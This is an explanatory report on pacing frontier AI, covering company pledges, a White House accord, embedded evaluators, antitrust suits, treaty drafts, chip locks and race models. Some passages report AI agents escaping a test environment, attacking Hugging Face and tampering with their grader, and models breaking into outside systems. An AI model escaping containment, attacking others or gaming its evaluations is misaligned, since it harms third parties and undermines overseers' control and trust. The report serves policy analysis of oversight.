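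How much a resignation changes the risk of disaster depends on who would take over the work. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one safety researcher reduces it to 9.9%. If her replacement is 80% as effective, her departure raises the risk by 0.02 percentage points, and useful work elsewhere could easily make up for that. If nobody as careful wants the job, it raises the risk by up to 0.1 points. But if her work mainly helps the company release dangerous models sooner, leaving could reduce the risk. The reply is much weaker for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable.

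People who leave an AI company can also move into outside oversight. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes his move to METR, which evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, which limits what a careful employee inside one of them can achieve. Evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and on remaining employees to explain what they are looking at.

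There is little sign that earlier departures changed OpenAI's course. By August 2024, only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Fortune (2024). He described people "individually giving up" without coordinating. Two years later, Robinson was still complaining that the company moved too fast.

OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 within two days of publishing their letter. They threatened to leave together, said what would make them stay, and had another employer ready to hire them. Safety researchers could try the same, but the 16 who remained in 2024 were about 1% of the company's employees. To have similar influence, they would need the engineers who build and run the models to join them.

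## AI companies' pledges to slow down

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together because each of them could see how many colleagues had signed the letter. An AI company that wants to slow down has no similar way to know whether its rivals will slow down too. If they don't, it loses customers, and somebody else builds the most capable models anyway. In 2026 the leading companies said they wanted to pace frontier AI, meaning to slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. They have agreed to outside checks, but they have not agreed on how fast is too fast or what should happen to a company that cheats.

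### From a dropped promise to a White House accord

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause on its own if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and by June it had pledged to slow down only if every rival did too. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". A Lawfare article quotes a leading company as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner".

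A promise to slow down only if others do makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who cooperates alone does worst. But if every company makes this promise, each waits for another to go first, and none can act until it can check whether the others are slowing down.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case a slowdown became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

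The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused some of its training.

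Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the escape as one of two reasons to slow down. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. His essay of 12 September proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
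2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours. On 18 September, four customers of the companies sued them for agreeing to slow down. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November.

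### What the companies have promised

The accord sets out four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
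- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable and sets no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also puts no one in charge of making sure the companies carry it out. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

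None of the four layers limits the speed of progress, so a company can move as fast as it likes without breaking the accord. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord although he had not backed pacing earlier that month. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he thought a company unsure of a product's safety should not release it.

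The accord is shallow by the measure of depth that Downs and his colleagues used for treaties. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the major companies already test their models before release. The outside auditor and the board committee are the parts most likely to change what the companies do, but the companies choose both.

Only Anthropic's promises include numbers. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

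Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these pledges as first steps towards a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants the waiting period to be 60 to 90 days for every leading company, and compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. There is some outside evidence for the delay, since the company had disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company might be able to confirm the dates.

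### What outside evaluators can see

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of the nonprofit METR office space and access to its internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

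| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Six | Six, for four months |
| **What they can examine** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| **Main limit** | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
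| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require narrow ones, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both had promised evaluators editorial independence in September, but on 5 October, before they agreed to these terms, they were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic said this account did not apply to all of its talks, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

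Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's arrangement but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The arrangement also does little to verify the pace of development. Apollo's task is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. To verify a limit on pace, evaluators would need to know when each large training run began, how much computing power it used, and which models were helping with the research. METR's broader access at Anthropic comes closer to providing this information.

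Evaluators would also need to compare companies. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to notice if one company was moving much faster than the rest. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could compare them if the contracts let its teams share what they learn.

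The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying the firm directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

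### Whether racing in secret would pay

If the companies did agree on a common limit, six weeks of secret work could give one of them a large advantage, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for this reason. The advantage could grow if the company used its secretly built model to help build the next one.

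A company caught breaking the limit might lose customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, but nothing the companies have signed would make it pay a fine. By the test given earlier, a penalty deters only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. Suppose that breaking the limit is worth $10 billion to a company and that exposure would cost it $4 billion in lost business. The penalty would then be too small to deter the company even if detection were certain.

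| Chance that others find out | Expected cost of exposure | Total penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1 billion | over $40 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | over $20 billion |
| 75% | $3 billion | over $13.3 billion |
| 100% | $4 billion | over $10 billion |

The company cheats in every row, even when it is certain to be caught. Better evaluators alone cannot deter it while it loses less from being caught than it gains from cheating. The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a similar point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

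A government could also take away the gain by forbidding a company to sell or use a model built in breach of the limit. The company would then keep its $10 billion only if it went undetected, and would lose $4 billion if caught. Cheating would become unprofitable once the chance of detection passed 10/14, or about 71%, even without a fine. The companies cannot arrange this among themselves, because none of them can forbid another to sell or use a model.

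The test assumes that the company cares what happens after it is caught. A company that expected self-improving AI to put it permanently ahead would be like a player in the last round of a repeated game. Threats of later punishment would not deter it, so the others would have to stop the training run before it finished.

Companies will break some pledges by accident. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta have reported models that broke into outside systems during tests. These companies resemble the erratic members described at the start of this report. Heavy penalties for every accident would give them a reason to hide accidents, so it would make more sense to punish concealment more severely than the accident.

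### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, as automatically illegal, even if the motive is good. Courts judge other agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to slow down could fall into the stricter category, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products less quickly. They would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

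Penalties create a similar problem. If the companies agreed to fine a member that moved faster than agreed, or to stop doing business with it, a court could treat them as a cartel punishing a member. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because each company can invite them in without consulting its rivals. This helps explain why the companies have made more progress on verification than on limits.

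Customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September, arguing that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve these products more slowly, which lowers the value of a subscription. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they do not claim the safety worries are fake, and that they rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents.

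Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without one as proof of intent.

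The companies can answer that praising an essay is different from agreeing to a limit, and that none of them has promised the others a particular pace. But the lawsuit gives them a reason to say less about their plans in public, and when a coalition's members hide their plans, it is harder to verify that they are complying.

Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse. The Lawfare article argues, by contrast, that uncertainty about the law discourages useful cooperation on safety and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

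A waiver that lets companies share incident warnings and testing methods is easier to defend than one that lets them set limits on one another. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them, and a regulator could impose the penalties that the accord lacks. Amodei wrote in September that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

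### An earlier plan for coordinated pauses

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers, once notified, would pause related work. The developers would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

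Alaga and Schuett described four ways AI developers might coordinate a pause. Developers might pause under public pressure alone, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and pause when it found a dangerous model, or be legally required to pause. Alaga and Schuett recognised that antitrust law could be an obstacle.

If AI companies had agreed to pause after a specific trigger, such as a failed test, the escape of OpenAI's agents could have led several of them to pause. OpenAI did pause some of its own training, but no rule required its rivals to do anything or set the conditions under which OpenAI could resume. A specific trigger also makes cheating easier to recognise, because a company that continues after a failed test has clearly broken the agreement, whereas companies can dispute what counts as "slowing down".

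Unlike the tariff treaties discussed earlier, the scheme gives a developer a reason to test less rigorously or hide a failed test, because reporting the failure stops its own work. A developer that has fallen behind is tempted to raise an alarm, since that could halt the leader. A common auditor would reduce both problems, as long as no developer could choose or dismiss it on its own.

### Too weak, or too good for the leaders?

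Supporters of pacing argue that extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Amodei thinks the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI might behave, but that current ones provide plenty to study. He believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei said the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

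Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was not worried enough to delay its stock-market listing. Its shares began trading on 19 November. They rose about 7% on the morning news of the training delay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

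Others expect rules on the pace of AI development to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large companies could afford to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China's state-run *China Daily* called the proposal a response to Chinese competition and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. China has an interest in portraying American safety rules as protectionism, but a limit that slowed every company equally would still benefit the leading company by preserving the current ranking.

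A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would not burden start-ups far behind it, but requiring audits and risk reports from every developer could cost them a great deal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei does not explain who would restrain the officials with the power to stop AI development.

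Some critics think the pledges are far too weak. The blog Tech Trenches compares the 14-day wait to the file of rules its author gives to AI coding agents, one of which ignored a rule written in capitals. The blog also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products while calling for a slower pace. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals for legislation but asks how anyone would enforce them. He thinks SpaceXAI or Meta could easily write a risk report that met the requirements without revealing much, and that Anthropic could too if it chose. He also notes that Amodei has promised to stop if safe AI proves impossible but has not explained how Anthropic would find that out.

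The criticism that the pledges are weak has more support so far than the criticism that the companies have formed a cartel. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay are the only definite limits any company has announced, and Anthropic can end both when it likes. But both criticisms could be true, because a law could burden small companies with paperwork and still leave the largest ones free to race.

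### Companies outside the group

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, or executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir. They may not oppose it. Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators, though he warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. But the signatories cannot hold other companies to a promise they have not made, including any start-up that reaches the frontier next year without signing.

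The larger gap in these pledges is that they leave out Chinese developers. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese companies, which he puts at six to twelve months at most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lead is six or seven months, and that it would be 13 or 14 if Chinese companies could not train on the output of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too.

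In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that pacing would not remove this advantage. His argument is weaker if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power and American companies do not.

The method of slowing down also matters. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Delaying the release of finished models would probably preserve the lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to copy. But a company that delays only its releases can keep building more capable models in private and use them to build the next ones.

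## Proposed agreements between states to limit AI

American AI companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, so a longer slowdown would need an agreement between governments. The United States proposed joint control of a new technology once before, in June 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States at the UN, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment.

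Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones. It also wanted to keep the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it never took effect.

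The veto was only one obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had a stockpile. Most UN members sided with the United States at the time, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which succeeded in 1949, and he might not have accepted any terms.

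Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee wrote the original proposal, thought the punishment clause added nothing to the plan and made Soviet agreement almost impossible. Only a war could punish a great power, whatever the voting rules.

### A draft treaty run by two governments

The most detailed proposal for AI keeps the veto and gives one to each founding state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. The treaty would stop its development, possibly for decades.

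An executive council made up of the United States and China would run the treaty. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could act alone to tighten the limits for up to 30 days. Other countries could join the treaty, and the founders could give some of them council seats.

The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

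| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Members would also have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at full speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone who stayed under the chip limit would therefore need a very long time to break the training ban.

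A member that suspected another of cheating would have increasingly severe options.

1. It asks for an explanation, which the accused must give within five days.
2. It asks the council for a challenge inspection. If the council agrees, the accused must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.
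4. As a last resort, members can take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Scher and colleagues propose that a state taking protective action must publish its target and say what would make it stop, and that the other members promise in advance not to retaliate. The same measures can apply to countries that never joined, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues spell out these terms because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but those strikes also led to inspectors losing access to Iran's uranium.

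### If the violator is a founder

These procedures work best against a third country, because the United States and China could agree to act against it. If American intelligence found signs of a secret training run in China, China would have to approve the inspection of its own site, because a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus. China could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

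The council that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of its germ weapons, than to the IAEA's board, their own comparison. The IAEA's board decides by vote, with no veto, so it was able to find Iran in breach despite Russian and Chinese objections.

The United States would still have some protection. Its inspectors could refuse to approve any declared Chinese training run above 10²², and the treaty's technical staff would have to give it all their data. It could also impose its own sanctions. The article on protective action lets a member act on "credible evidence" without the council's permission. If China complained that an American cyberattack had gone too far, the United States could veto any such finding too. A dispute between the founders would therefore soon move outside the treaty's procedures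 and become a contest between two nuclear powers.

Changing what happens when the founders disagree would help. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. With two founders, China and the United States, the equivalent rule would let an inspection proceed unless both objected. The draft already limits each country to 20 such inspections a year, so neither founder could use them to harass the other endlessly. Either could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty, whereas the current draft lets it refuse lawfully.

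### Leaving the agreement

The draft lets a member withdraw on the same grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with 12 months' notice. North Korea kept its reactor and fuel rods when it announced that it was leaving that treaty. A state leaving the AI treaty would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the notice period, and would remain subject to protective action afterwards. A government leaving in order to race ahead on AI would be very unlikely to comply, so the rule would mainly give the other members early warning.

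Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the exit terms of eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. These terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. None of the agreements sets conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved.

| Agreement | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
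| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
| START, ABM Treaty | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but the treaty says three.)

Finke chose a notice period of four months because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre. Members would then need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Four months would be fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

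Finke's notice period protects the member that wants to leave, while the 12 months in the other draft protect the members that stay. The difference matters most if a founder leaves, because the United States and China already have large data centres and either could begin a banned training run on the day its notice expired. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could catch up.

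Finke also wants the agreement to run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely speed up again. If members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Finke acknowledges that a known end date gives companies a reason to prepare for a race in the final months. The option to extend reduces this problem, because nobody can be sure which year will be the last.

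### Locks on AI chips

Scher and colleagues mention two firmer ways to hold members to the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, or new chips could be built to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores using a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, to monitor the chip's work. The processor could give other countries proof of what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses.

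Proof and blocking affect a cheat differently. Better proof speeds up detection, but it cannot restrain the impulsive member of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose discount factor of 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.5. A lock reduces the prize itself. If the others can switch off the chips partway through a secret training run, so that cheating brings 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold falls to

(3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1) = 0.2.

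The impulsive member now does better by keeping to the limits. If the lock cuts the prize below 3, even a member that doesn't care about the future has no reason to cheat.

All this depends on countries trusting the lock, and China and the United States would each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each side, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. International staff would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only a 10% chance if there were 100. The test therefore works best against a large secret training project, which would need many sabotaged devices, and less well against someone stealing a finished model, who might need only one.

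A shutdown switch meant for states that break the agreement could also be used against a state that complies. If the United States and China each had a 2% chance per year of using their switches in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, the chance that at least one of them would do so within ten years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Expiring licences are safer because a government can renew them after the dispute ends. Requiring more governments to approve a shutdown would prevent some misuse but, as with keys to a nuclear weapon, would also make legitimate use harder.

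### When inspection reveals too much

Better verification is useful only if governments will accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security, because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal information that would help an attacker.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A secret programme costs 2 in each period and has a 10% chance of succeeding. Success would be worth 100 to the cheat. The agreement is worth 20 to it, and it loses that benefit if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the other side detects the work first. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of losing the agreement deters cheating if

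0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9 × chance of detection) × 20 ≥ 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 − 2.

The chance of detection has to be at least 33%. Suppose that inspections with more than a 25% chance of detection would expose so much of the inspected state's defences that its rival would gain by attacking. No level of inspection would then satisfy both states, even though both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 partly because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The cases support the theory, though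 governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can use fear of spying as an excuse.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, examines arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI. Inspectors need to see more when peaceful and forbidden work look alike, and if the technology is used throughout a country's economy and army, they also learn more of the country's secrets. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence, because they think racing to build it would endanger the winner too, so states would have less to gain from cheating and need less monitoring.

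AI companies already face a version of this conflict between verification and secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed many details from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

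Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see all the code and data for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Military and intelligence data centres would be monitored less closely, which is probably the only way to get governments to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would use those data centres. Chips that report only whether a training run complied with the treaty could ease this conflict between secrecy and verification, if both sides trusted them.

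Governments may also accept more inspection at some times than at others. According to a New Books Network summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements. On this account, a change of leader that makes a member less reliable can also be the reason for an agreement.

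### Limits on computing power

The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Training compute becomes a worse measure of a model's capabilities as training methods improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on chips would slow progress even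 if they could not stop it.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years, and the treaty would allow that training with inspectors present. After about 8.4 years it would take 10²², and anyone could train it without telling anybody. If the requirement fell to a sixth each year, the times would be about 2.6 and 5.1 years.

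This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares verifying limits on AI with verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, a comparison that fits this part of the draft especially well.

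Negotiators could instead limit how capable models are. OpenAI has proposed comparing companies' models by how well they predict text after their initial training. Mowshowitz welcomes the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but points out that the score doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they were released almost three years apart. Negotiators who relied on this score alone would have seen almost no progress in that time.

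### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would restrain one another even without a treaty, because any state close to dominating the world through AI would face sabotage by the others. Rivals could corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

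Unlike sanctions, sabotage deprives a violator of prohibited AI before the violator can use it, so it could restrain even a government that ignores later punishment. It also needs no vote, so neither founder of a treaty could veto it.

Soon after the paper appeared, critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to strike before its rival succeeds, relying on intelligence about how close the rival is. That intelligence will be poor because, as the policy writer Aditya Sinha notes in The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

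Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is secretly close to superintelligence. Spies would notice 80% of the time if it were, but would also raise the alarm 10% of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival really is close is

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

Seven out of ten attacks would hit a country that was far from superintelligence and might have nuclear weapons. A successful attack may also only delay the country, because it keeps its researchers and can rebuild somewhere harder to find.

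Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind in an AI race (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A government willing to run that risk might also risk sabotage.

### Four outcomes of a race

Whether states need threats or inspections at all depends on how much each government fears losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a leading state and a trailing one. Several of the researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium or at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

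Each of the two states chooses to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. Pausing is safe but slow. There are four possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the gap between the states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad losing control would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

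- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause, because they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because they fear losing to the other more than they fear a catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and will race if it does not.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The figures below, which come from the model's equations, give the level of harm from losing control at which each possibility begins, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. They assume that the winner takes everything and that uncertainty is low.

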